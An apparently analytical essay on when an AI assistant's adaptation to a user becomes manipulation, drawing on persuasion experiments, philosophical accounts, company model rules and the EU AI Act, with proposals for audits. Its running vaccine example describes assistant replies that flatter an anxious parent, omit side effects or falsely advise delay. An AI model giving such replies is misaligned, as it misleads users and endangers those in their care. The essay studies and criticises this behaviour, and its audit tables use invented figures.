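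Users may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind because they thought it couldn't really hold an opinion or had a fixed one.

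Arguing back helps people find the weak points in a case, so those who do less of it may be giving up a useful defence. It is harder to show that arguing less caused the extra persuasion, since people who find an argument convincing also have less to say against it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research that points the same way, in which people were more open to an opposing political message when they believed an AI had written it.

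If Tomaino is right, matching a user's style could make an assistant less persuasive, because an assistant that sounds like a friend might seem more worth arguing with. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the possibility is another reason not to assume that a more human manner always makes an assistant more influential.

### Why the results conflict

Tailoring helps only if different arguments work on different people. The most it can add is:

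gain from tailoring = average effect of each person's best argument − effect of the argument that works best on average

Suppose one argument moves half of the readers by 9 points and the rest by 8, and a second argument does the reverse. Either argument moves the average reader by 8.5 points. Perfect tailoring, which gives each reader the argument that works better on them, moves everyone by 9, a gain of half a point. If the effects were 12 and 2 instead, either argument would average 7 points and perfect tailoring would gain 5. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small gain as a sign that people mostly respond to political messages in similar ways.

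The persuader also has to guess correctly. In the second example, someone who picked the right argument for 60% of readers would average 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 points, a gain of 1 point instead of 5. This is one reason the choice of trait matters. A copywriter who knows that a customer is adventurous has an obvious way to sell a weekend in Rome, but a campaigner who knows that a voter is 45 and has a job has little idea which argument on immigration will work. Rahman and colleagues' assistant had details such as income and household, which are relevant to an investment.

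Prior opinions affect how far people's views can shift. Few people have firm views on a particular weekend break, while most voters had heard a lot about Trump and Harris before a chatbot discussed them. However, there is little evidence that tailoring works best on people with weak opinions. Argyle and colleagues divided participants by their initial views and generally found no significant difference between the approaches in any group. Prior opinions may therefore better explain why total persuasion varies between experiments than why the benefit of tailoring varies.

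The choice of control group can also affect whether a study finds a benefit from personalization. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the reader, appeals tailored to someone else, and generic appeals. The wrongly personalized appeals consistently did worst, while the correctly personalized ones beat the generic ones in only one of two studies. If the studies had left out the generic appeals, both would have found a benefit from personalization.

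Other designs measure the whole effect of a tailored message. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, compared three groups. One read a single message that an AI had tailored to their stated reasons, another had a three-round conversation, and a control group chatted about an unrelated topic such as cats versus dogs. This is a sensible way to test whether people need the conversation, but comparing the tailored message with an unrelated chat can't show how much a good generic message would have done.

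### How much of AI persuasion tailoring explains

In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, a personalized conversation moved people by about 8.9 points, of which 0.43, or about 5%, came from personal information. Experiments with generic messages also support a low figure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies in the field used one message for everyone, so much of language models' reputation for persuasion comes from untailored messages.

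The 5% covers only information that the model had in advance. Every chatbot in the trial could also tailor its argument by reading what the participant typed and answering their objections. Comparing conversations with fixed messages gives a rough upper limit on the effect of this tailoring. GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9.0 in conversation. If the whole difference came from adapting to what people wrote, that adaptation would account for about a third of the conversation's effect. The true share is probably lower, since a conversation also gives the model time to make more claims, and Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversations.

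More detailed information about a person might make tailored arguments more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had only a few demographic facts and a simple instruction to use them. But Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their models people's own reasons for their views, and found a smaller benefit. None of these trials used the months of private conversation that an assistant with a memory can draw on, which might reveal the worry behind a question.

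Small gains also matter more when people are close to undecided. If opinions were spread evenly over the 100-point scale, shifting everyone by 0.43 points would move about 4,300 people per million across the midpoint. The 8.5-point untailored part of the effect would move about 85,000.

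## Which kinds of adaptation count as manipulation

An assistant can change someone's belief fairly or unfairly, whatever the size of the change. A chatbot that gives a voter twenty accurate facts might shift an opinion by ten points without wronging anyone, while one that flatters a worried parent might wrong her even if her opinion moves by a single point. To distinguish these cases, we need an account of what manipulation is. Philosophers have offered several, and they disagree about some of the vaccine replies.

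A simple answer is that adaptation becomes manipulation when it deceives. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. This definition covers the reply that falsely told the parent there was no rush. It doesn't cover the reply that opened with the body's own defences and left out the fever and the sore leg, because every sentence in that reply is true. It also doesn't cover guilt trips, which people call manipulative even when nobody lies.

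### Four tests

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the person isn't aware of how someone is influencing them and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits misdirection, and would fit subliminal advertising if that worked as well as people imagine. The usual counterexample is nagging, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor its purpose, and guilt trips and peer pressure are about as open.

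The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tests for manipulation by asking whether an influence sufficiently engages people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This is a version of the older idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Hardly anything bypasses reason completely, since even a person being guilt-tripped is still thinking. But a looser reading of the idea would cover influences that work without much deliberation and that few people would call manipulative. For example, a graphic photograph of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, and a good suit at a job interview is poor evidence of what the applicant is usually like. Sunstein's word "sufficiently" allows for such cases, but somebody then has to decide how much reflection is enough. In a 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition and argues that the law can manage with an approximate one.

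*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) argues that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of one of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion. This account fits open pressure less easily, because a father who gives in to a teenager's nagging for a phone may have accurate beliefs about the phone. Noggle has since suggested that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake, but it isn't obvious that pressure always works that way.

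Philosophers who hold views like Noggle's also disagree about whose standards count. In his 1996 version, the manipulator has to regard the belief or feeling as faulty. Others say it has to be faulty in fact. The difference matters a great deal for a chatbot because it may not have any views, including about which beliefs or feelings are faulty.

Michael Klenk (2022) argues that people manipulate when they try to influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to that person. A salesman who will use either a sound argument or a sob story, whichever closes the sale, seems to be manipulating his customers even when he uses a sound argument. The interview suit is a problem for this account too, because most applicants wear it to get the job and give little thought to whether it reveals a reason to hire them.

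### The tests applied to the vaccine replies

The table applies each account to the five replies. The last row adds the case where the reply repeats the parent's phrase "toxin load" as if it named something real. None of these philosophers discussed the example, so the verdicts are inferences.

| Adaptation | Hidden influence | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Falling short of ideals (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
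|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual register | Yes, if it makes the claims more credible | Yes, if it works as a shortcut | No, if the claims stay the same | Depends on why the style was chosen |
| Plain vocabulary | No | No | No | No, if the aim was clarity |
| Her son's preschool | No; she can see the tailoring | No | No | No, if the aim was to explain |
| Natural framing, side effects left out | Yes; she can't see what was selected | Partly | Yes, if the omission was meant to mislead | Depends on why the frame was chosen |
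| Stance changed to please | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone knew the advice was bad | Yes |
| Repeating "toxin load" | Probably | Probably | Only if meant to mislead | Yes, if nobody cared whether it misled |

Plain words are harmless on all four accounts. If "getting this many shots" changes the parent's belief, it does so by letting her understand a claim she can then question. She can see that the words are plain and can probably guess why.

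They also nearly agree on the last of the five replies, where the assistant told her that spreading out the shots was gentler. The advice depended on her mood, and she had no way of knowing that. The assistant said "You know your baby" instead of telling her about the risk of waiting. The reply left her with a false belief, and whatever produced it was aimed at winning her approval. Only Noggle's original account might not count this as manipulation, because an assistant that doesn't know the advice is bad isn't trying to mislead anybody. But whether or not the reply is manipulative, it is sycophantic, and the assistant has failed her just as a doctor who gave the same advice out of ignorance would have.

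Whether matching a user's register counts as manipulation depends on facts that experimenters haven't fully settled. If casual English makes a claim no more believable, then using it isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because there is no influence to hide. The experiments described earlier give little reason to think that matched style reliably affects belief. If a larger experiment found that it raised belief in true and false claims alike, it would count as manipulation on the accounts based on hiddenness and reflection, even though the assistant's output would be the same.

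The accounts disagree most about the framed reply, partly because it opens with a point that is true and relevant to what she cares about (vaccines get the body to build its own defences) but leaves out the fever and the sore leg. The opening alone passes Noggle's test and probably Sunstein's. The omission is harder to defend. If she now expects no side effects, her belief falls short of the ideal, and she is likely to find that out when her baby gets a fever.

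Even the opening worries some philosophers. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, which can include getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the parent books the appointment because she now thinks of vaccines as a natural product, like honey. Her decision is correct but rests on a confusion, and on Renzo's view a reply written to exploit that confusion would be manipulative.

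Whether repeating "toxin load" counts as manipulation depends mostly on intention. The user introduced the phrase herself, so the assistant didn't sneak it in, but the reply confirmed an assumption she may never have examined. On Noggle's account, a model that repeats the phrase out of habit hasn't attempted to manipulate her. On Klenk's, the habit itself could be the fault if the model's developers never asked how such repetition affects people. A reply that used the phrase and questioned it in the same sentence would help her on any of these accounts.

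### If hidden influence is manipulation, so is friendship

Hidden influence isn't always manipulation. Friends constantly pick up each other's accents and turns of phrase, usually without noticing, and it would be absurd to call this manipulation even when it makes them more persuasive to each other.

Defenders of the account can point to the second half of the definition, which requires that people couldn't easily become aware of the influence. If a man comes back from a month in Glasgow with a new accent, his family will tell him. The parent sees only the reply written to her, so she can't compare it with another version. An assistant's convergence is therefore more hidden than a friend's, but only by degree, since many people never discover whom they have been copying.

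Other accounts hold that manipulators hide their intention, not necessarily the influence itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield argues that they keep their intentions deniable. A company that tuned its assistant's slang because slang sold subscriptions would be concealing a plan, whereas a friend who picks up your accent would not. This view seems closer to right, but the nagging teenager is again a counterexample, because the teenager's intention is obvious.

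It makes more sense to treat hiddenness as a reason to look closely at an adaptation than as proof of manipulation. People can't challenge an influence they don't notice, which makes a bad one more dangerous, but many hidden influences are harmless. Openness isn't a full defence either, since the investors in the stock-ranking experiment noticed the tailoring and were swayed anyway.

### No wording is neutral

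An assistant that ignored the parent's style would still have to write in some style, and whatever it put first would get more of her attention. Surgeons have the same problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to give one first. Some defenders of nudges (subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices) conclude that deliberate framing can't be manipulative, because nobody can avoid framing.

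Every reply has some slant, but that doesn't license a company to pick the slant that gets it the answer it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good analogy for this. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. As the doors close, he bumps a rival for the job out onto the platform. The crowding excuses his accidental bumps, but not this deliberate one.

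The objection does show that refusing to adapt isn't neutral. A formal reply in standard English suits some parents better than others, and a parent who can't follow it may rely on whatever she last heard from a neighbour. A designer therefore can't avoid responsibility by giving everyone the same text.

The surgeon doesn't have to choose a frame at random. Giving both figures adds only a clause and leaves the patient less dependent on either. A writer can also ask whether the same frame would still have seemed right if it had favoured the opposite conclusion. If the baby had an immune disorder and the sound advice were to delay some vaccines, a reply might not dwell on how naturally the body responds to them, and that would mean the frame was chosen to win the argument.

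### Doctors and teachers adapt their framing too

A paediatrician who learned that a mother likes to keep things natural might begin by talking about the immune system, and most people would call that good bedside manner. If framing a reply this way is manipulative, then much good medicine and teaching is manipulative too.

Shlomo Cohen more or less accepts this, arguing in a 2025 book that manipulation has no sharp boundary, that it includes much of the tact social life depends on, and that it isn't typically bad. This view is consistent, but it leaves "manipulation" with little use as a criticism, and people who complain that a chatbot manipulated them are plainly criticizing the chatbot. Those who want to keep using the word as a criticism need to explain what the paediatrician does differently.

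Under Keith Dowding's conditions for fair persuasion in a democracy, persuaders shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This strict standard would rule out a good deal of moral reframing, and nearly every appeal to values by an assistant, assuming it has no values of its own.

This seems too strict. A doctor who doesn't share a patient's religion can truthfully tell him that his clergy permit the treatment. The doctor is reasoning from what the patient believes without pretending to believe it. An assistant does the same when it says, "Since you'd like her body to do the work, here is how vaccines use it," and this is honest as long as the connection is real. An assistant that claimed to be keen on natural living itself would be pretending to share the user's belief.

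Patricia Greenspan argues that the wrong of manipulation depends on the terms of the relationship. A bluff that is fair in a poker game would be disgraceful coming from a physician. An assistant that parents consult about a baby's health invites the physician's standard, regardless of any disclaimer. Under that standard, the opening about the immune system is fine, but the assistant should also have mentioned the fever, as a good paediatrician would, if only to keep the mother from panicking.

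In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug without being convinced it is the best course, because the physician has made clear that refusal would be upsetting. They call this manipulation even though the drug is medically necessary. Many philosophers think manipulating someone for their own good is still wrong, even when good consequences outweigh the wrong. One sign that the wrong remains is that it would have been better to get the same result openly. In the parent's case, the assistant could easily have done this by keeping its opening and adding a sentence about side effects.

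### Manipulation without a manipulator

Several of these tests depend on what the influencer intended, and a language model may not intend anything. If it matches the parent's lower-case typing because its training texts usually kept the same style throughout, the match isn't part of a plan.

However, people can manipulate others with very little plan. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who showers extravagant gifts on relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. She still has feelings about her relatives, though, and it isn't clear that a model has anything equivalent.

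The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case closer to chatbots. An algorithm tries out variations on a website and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or votes for a candidate. It might well settle on tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Another is to keep the requirement and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Some philosophers take the middle position that machines manipulate in a looser sense or have "manipulation-like" effects. One could also blame designers who didn't take enough care.

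That last response fits OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 quite well. Nobody at the company seems to have wanted a flattering model, but judging the episode by how careful the designers were identifies someone who could have done better. Oddly, though, if assistants from two companies sent the parent the same reply, word for word, it would be manipulative only when it came from the careless company, even though her belief would have moved just as far in either case.

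So it helps to ask about blame and protection separately. Blame for manipulating the parent may depend on intentions and care, but whether she needs protection depends on what the reply did to her belief and how, and steering, as defined earlier, requires no intention. Anne Barnhill makes the related point that in applied ethics generally, it is often more useful to isolate the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether it is a problem than to agree on a definition first.

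### Dialect as respect and as impersonation

If a user writes in African American English, there is a good case that the assistant shows respect by answering in it, because people shouldn't have to switch to standard English to get a serious answer. Kou and colleagues found that chat models already pick up British spelling more readily than African American English, which implies that African American English needs correcting in a way that British spelling doesn't.

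The case against matching a user's dialect is that it suggests a shared background, which an assistant doesn't have. If the user trusts the advice more because it seems to come from someone like her, that extra trust comes from a false impression. On Noggle's account, a deliberate attempt to create that impression would be manipulative even if it failed. It might well fail, because people in one study relied less on an assistant that used their own group's language variety.

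A suit worn to a job interview creates an impression on thin evidence, but interviewers can discount it because everybody knows that applicants dress up. If users come to know equally well that assistants match dialects, a matched reply will mislead fewer of them about who or what is writing, and matching will look more like good manners.

Matching a user's grammar also differs from claiming to belong to their community. A reply about the sister "who keep dragging you" to the movies follows the user's grammar, but one that began "we all got a sister like that" would claim a family and a community that the program doesn't have. Meta's AI character Liv made this kind of false claim, because its profile gave it a race, a sexuality and children. A chatbot could do the equivalent of the vaccine example without any dialect by saying "as a mom, I get it."

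A safe policy would let users choose the language variety and never let the assistant claim to belong to a group. This policy would not prevent caricature, which can insult people without manipulating them.

### OpenAI's rules

AI companies and legislators have had to write rules while philosophers still disagree. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models with the EU's legal ban on manipulative AI. The entries are again inferences, because none of these texts covers the parent's question.

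| Adaptation | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Allowed without an explicit request | Allowed | Not prohibited |
| Vocabulary | Allowed without an explicit request | Allowed | Not prohibited |
| Examples | Allowed if the facts stay the same | Allowed if the example doesn't mislead | Not prohibited |
| Framing | Opening allowed; omission probably not | Opening allowed; omission probably not | Not prohibited, since the advice is sound |
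| Stance | Not allowed merely to please | Not allowed | Prohibited only if all the legal conditions hold, including significant harm |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says that on objective questions, the facts in a reply shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question. The assistant may sympathize with a user's view but shouldn't change its own position just to agree. It also shouldn't steer users to pursue its own agenda, including by emphasizing facts selectively or leaving things out.

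OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how these rules fit with accommodation. Tone and style are defaults that a model can adjust from implicit cues, such as the parent's hurried typing. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can change them, and they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Users have to ask for a different factual stance, so the change is visible to them. This draws the line just below the top level of the ladder and makes the user's explicit choice matter, much as Giles and Gardikiotis's distinction between customization and personalization does.

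The rule assumes that a model can change its style without changing its factual claims, but often it can't. "Nah, totally fine" changes the claim along with the tone, though the rule permits only the change of tone. The rule also lets a model match the user's brevity, but a shorter answer can leave out a caveat that the rule requires it to keep. OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and says that its production models don't yet fully match it.

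The rule against agendas is also somewhat less relevant to this parent. A reply that tells her what she wants to hear may serve no agenda, so the rule on changing position has to cover it. The agenda rule matters more if a company has something to gain. OpenAI separately commits to optimizing replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

### Anthropic's disclosure test

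In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement in its model, Claude, to imposing strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate particular situations. It concedes that judgement is less predictable. Under the constitution, Claude may adapt its tone and style to the setting while its values stay the same. It may also choose what to emphasize and frame hard news compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead.

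For manipulation, the constitution has a test that people could equally apply to themselves. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test works well on the vaccine replies. Imagine that each one came with an honest note about how it was written:

- "This is casual because your message was."
- "This mentions your son's preschool because it's a familiar example of meeting new germs."
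- "This starts with her natural defences because you said you like things natural, and it leaves out the fever because that spoiled the effect."
- "This says there's no rush because you seemed anxious."

Nobody would mind sending the notes about tone and preschool. The note on framing is fine up to the word "and", the point at which the adaptation becomes objectionable under the philosophical accounts. The last reply would no longer work if its note were sent with it.

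The test has three weaknesses. It requires the model to have an accurate explanation of why it wrote what it did, and a model that picked up "toxin load" from the parent's message may not have one. It also requires decent standards for what the model would be comfortable disclosing, since many salespeople would happily explain their methods. Finally, the test is hypothetical, so the model can apply it without telling the parent anything, whereas a real note would give her a chance to object.

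### The EU's ban and its harm threshold

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
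2. The system uses at least one of those techniques.
3. The technique aims at materially distorting people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but no human has to intend the manipulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators widened the original proposal so that a harmful effect is enough. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they appear in its training data or because training on human feedback rewards them. However, if the manipulative behaviour is incidental, the provider can avoid the ban if it took appropriate precautions.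 The law is therefore fairly close to the view that designers are at fault when they don't take enough care.

The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The Commission points out that, under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. A reply with no false sentences could therefore, in principle, meet the ban's conditions about technique and distortion.

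The harm threshold removes most accommodation from the law's reach. The framed reply encourages the parent to vaccinate on time, which does her baby no significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply, whatever methods the reply used. In one of the Commission's own examples, even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking falls outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would have to call that chatbot manipulative, but the legal test is whether its influence is harmful enough to forbid.

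The reply that told the parent to spread out the shots is harder to judge. Harm to "another person" counts, so harm to the baby counts even though she never read the message. If she caught whooping cough while unprotected, the harm could be severe and irreversible, and the Commission considers both factors, along with the victim's vulnerability and the number of people affected. It is also less forgiving of false statements when a company offers a system for sensitive uses such as health. But an authority would have to show that the system used a prohibited technique, that the technique appreciably impaired the parent's ability to decide, and that this plausibly led to the harm. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

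The ban would almost certainly not cover one bad reply, but it could plausibly cover a chatbot that regularly told anxious parents to delay if the provider knew and did nothing. Personalization makes such a pattern harder to establish because the same chatbot would be giving calm parents good advice. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but the Commission allows them to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized.

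It is still uncertain how regulators will use these powers. The guidelines aren't binding, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, and authorities have to assess each case on its own facts. The ban has applied since February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes an amending law that added two more prohibitions to the article from 2 December 2026. The ban on manipulation remains in force.

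## How to measure the difference between adapting and steering

Style scores and belief shifts are both easy to measure, but neither shows whether an assistant has informed a user or steered her. A style score such as LSM can stay the same when the assistant reverses its advice. A belief shift shows that a reply had an effect but not why. Suppose the parent in the vaccine example starts at 50 on a 100-point scale of confidence in the schedule. A formal reply would take her to 55, and a reply in her own plain wording would take her to 62. The extra 7 points could mean she understood the plain reply better, or trusted it because it sounded like her.

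A belief shift of zero can also mislead. Suppose a user's belief starts at 40 and an unadapted reply would have moved it to 60, but the assistant tells her what she wants to hear and her belief stays at 40. The flattering reply has left her 20 points below where she would have been. Researchers therefore need to compare a user's belief after an adapted reply with what it would have been after an unadapted one, not only with what it was beforehand.

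Auditors can also check whether an assistant makes the same claims to users who write in different styles. Experimenters can test whether matching a user's style helps good arguments more than bad ones, and whether the effect persists once people know about the matching.

### Comparing the claims in different replies

To compare claims, an auditor starts by asking the same question many times in different writing styles, such as formal English and hurried lower case, while changing nothing else, as in the audits described earlier. The auditor should also word each version in more than one way. Cheon used five paraphrases of every item so that the effect of one odd phrase wouldn't be mistaken for a general effect.

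The next step is to break each reply into separate claims, such as "fever is common" and "postponing doses leaves her unprotected for longer", and compare the lists:

claim overlap = claims in both replies / distinct claims in either reply

This is Jaccard similarity again, applied to claims instead of words. If a formal reply makes five claims, and a casual reply repeats three of them and adds a new one, the two replies share three of six distinct claims, so the overlap is 3/6 = 0.50.

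Stance and certainty need separate scores because a dropped "usually" is easy to miss in a list of claims. The table shows invented averages for two assistants that each answered the parent's question many times in both styles.

| Measure | Steady assistant | Drifting assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Style similarity between formal and casual replies (LSM) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claim overlap between two replies to the same message | 0.80 | 0.80 |
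| Claim overlap between a formal and a casual reply | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Recommends vaccinating on time, formal / casual | 98% / 97% | 98% / 80% |
| Stated certainty that the schedule is safe (0–100), formal / casual | 90 / 89 | 90 / 72 |

Both assistants change their style by the same amount, so an auditor who measured only style could not tell them apart. The claims in two replies to an identical message overlap by only 0.80, so 0.80 is the baseline. The steady assistant's overlap hardly falls below this when the parent writes casually, so it changes its style but keeps its claims. The drifting assistant changes both. It also recommends vaccinating on time less often to the casual writer and sounds less sure that the schedule is safe.

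Claim overlap gives every claim equal weight, so leaving out the sore leg lowers the score as much as leaving out when to call a doctor. It also ignores order, so a reply that opens with the body's natural defences scores the same as one that mentions them last. Auditors can partly correct for these weaknesses by reading the missing claims and recording which claim comes first. Casual questions also tend to get shorter answers, which have room for fewer claims. Asking for a fixed length in some of the tests would show how much of the difference is due to brevity.

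Overlap also doesn't show which of two different replies is better. Judging that requires comparing each reply with a correct answer, as Balani and Panda did in their audit of statistical reports. Their grader saw the correct interpretation of each result, but the model writing the report did not. They scored conclusions and tone separately, which is the closest published example of the approach described here.

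A control condition also helps. Cheon included users who were concerned about climate change as well as users who doubted it. The models barely reacted to concern, so their reaction to doubt wasn't just a response to strong feelings. An audit of style could use British and American spelling as the control, since spelling shouldn't affect vaccine advice. If the assistant's claims changed as much between "colour" and "color" as between formal and casual English, it would be sensitive to wording in general, and the auditor would have no evidence that it treats casual writers differently.

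### Testing good and bad arguments

An assistant that makes identical claims to everyone might still persuade people by sounding like them. The test described earlier for telling a shortcut from closer reading can show whether it does. Experimenters randomly assign each person a reply that either matches their style or doesn't, with either a sound or an unsound argument for the same conclusion. Giving parents bad arguments about vaccines would be unethical, so an invented issue, like the flood barrier in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, is safer. A separate group of careful readers should first confirm which arguments are sound.

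Researchers can then calculate two numbers from the average belief shifts:

added persuasion = average shift with matching − average shift without it

added discernment = (sound − unsound, with matching) − (sound − unsound, without it)

The averages in the first formula cover both kinds of argument. The invented results below are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Reply | Sound argument | Unsound argument | Added persuasion | Added discernment |
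|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmatched | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| Matched, assistant A | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Matched, assistant B | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Matched, assistant C | 12 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Assistant A's style works as a shortcut to persuasion, because it makes sound and unsound arguments more persuasive by the same amount. Assistant B's style doesn't change the average shift in belief, but it makes people respond more to the quality of the argument, which is good evidence that it helped them understand or think about what they read.

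Assistant C's results are harder to judge, and real results may well look like them. The assistant mostly helps the sound argument, but the unsound one gains a point too. Its makers could truthfully advertise that it improves people's judgement, even though it also makes bad arguments more convincing.

A wider gap doesn't always mean better judgement. If matching doubled every reaction, the shifts would go from 8 and 4 to 16 and 8, and the gap would grow from 4 to 8 even though the unsound argument had become twice as persuasive. The result is most reassuring when the unsound argument becomes less persuasive, as it does with assistant B. Experimenters could also ask readers a few factual questions about the reply. If those who saw the matched version answer more questions correctly, better understanding becomes a more likely explanation.

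Wheeler, Petty and Bizer (2005) used a design like this in two consumer research experiments, reported in *Self-Schema Matching and Attitude Change*, that matched advertisements to people's personalities. The quality of the arguments affected people's attitudes more when the advertisement matched their level of extroversion. The same was true of matching to their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. Matching could therefore increase or decrease persuasion, depending on how good the arguments were. This may explain some of the backfires that Teeny and colleagues describe.

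These results suggest that matching prompts closer reading, but Wheeler and colleagues matched advertisements to people's views of themselves, not to their way of writing. They also compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, so a mismatch may have made people read less carefully. None of the chatbot experiments described earlier varied both style matching and argument quality, but a follow-up to the experiment by Rahman and colleagues could do this by giving half of the assistants weak evidence.

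### How many people these experiments need

Small effects take a lot of people to detect. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from setting the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points and the difference to detect is 3 points, each group needs n = 2 × 7.85 × (25/3)², or about 1,090 people.

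A standard deviation of 25 is realistic. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, changes in people's willingness to invest in the assistant's favourite company had standard deviations of 21 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. With 120 people on each side of a comparison, that experiment could reliably detect differences of about 9 points or more, three times the difference in this example.

Testing discernment takes more people because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 and an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

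| Difference to detect | People per group, matched against unmatched | Total for those two groups | Total for a discernment test with four groups |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 points | 120 | 240 | 970 |
| 5 points | 390 | 780 | 3,140 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 2,180 | 8,720 |
| 1 point | 9,810 | 19,620 | 78,490 |

Detecting assistant C's 3-point gain in discernment would therefore take nearly 9,000 people. That is expensive but possible, since several of the persuasion trials described earlier were larger. Detecting a 1-point gain would take about as many people as the largest of those trials.

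Researchers could save money by having each person read several replies, some matched to their style and some not, because one person's reactions tend to vary less than different people's do. But participants would probably notice the assistant switching styles, which could change the effect. The experiment should also cover many topics, because a thousand people reading about one flood barrier can give a precise result that may not hold for any other topic.

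### Telling people about the adaptation

An influence that works only while people don't know about it is a good reason to worry. Experimenters can test for this by telling some participants that the assistant may match their writing style, then checking whether matching still affects their beliefs. People who get unmatched replies should see the same notice, because any notice might make people more suspicious of the assistant.

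Suppose that without a notice, belief shifts by 8 points after a matched reply and 5 after an unmatched one. With the notice, the shifts are 5.5 and 4.5. The notice has therefore cut the effect of matching from 3 points to 1. An experimenter who left out the unmatched groups would see only the drop from 8 to 5.5 and would attribute all of it to people discounting the matched style, although half a point came from general suspicion. Detecting the 2-point reduction reliably would take about 19,600 people, because it is again a difference between two differences.

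An effect that survives disclosure isn't necessarily fair. People may have kept their new belief because the reply gave them good reasons, because they ignored the notice, or because they couldn't work out how much to discount the reply. Results on disclosure are mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which personalized messages kept their advantage after people learned that the messages were personalized, but the campaign chatbot described earlier lost some of its influence once people read its instructions.

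The wording of the notice probably matters, since "Responses may be personalized" gives the parent nothing to act on. Showing her the unadapted reply beside the adapted one would let her see what had changed, including anything the assistant had left out. If she still preferred the advice in the adapted reply, that would be better evidence that she accepted it because of the reasons given for it.

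Researchers should also compare how much people were influenced with how much they think they were. After the conversation, they could ask participants what rating they would have given without it. Nobody can know the right answer for one person, but researchers can compare group averages. If matching people's style adds 3 points to their actual belief shift but only half a point to their own estimates of that shift, then on average they have missed most of its effect.

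Rahman and colleagues measured both how far participants moved and how influenced they felt, but in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Participants who started further from the assistant's ranking moved more (r = .40) but felt only slightly more influenced, if at all (r = .12, which could be chance). This indirect evidence suggests that asking users whether an assistant influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring what they believe.

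### What existing tests would miss

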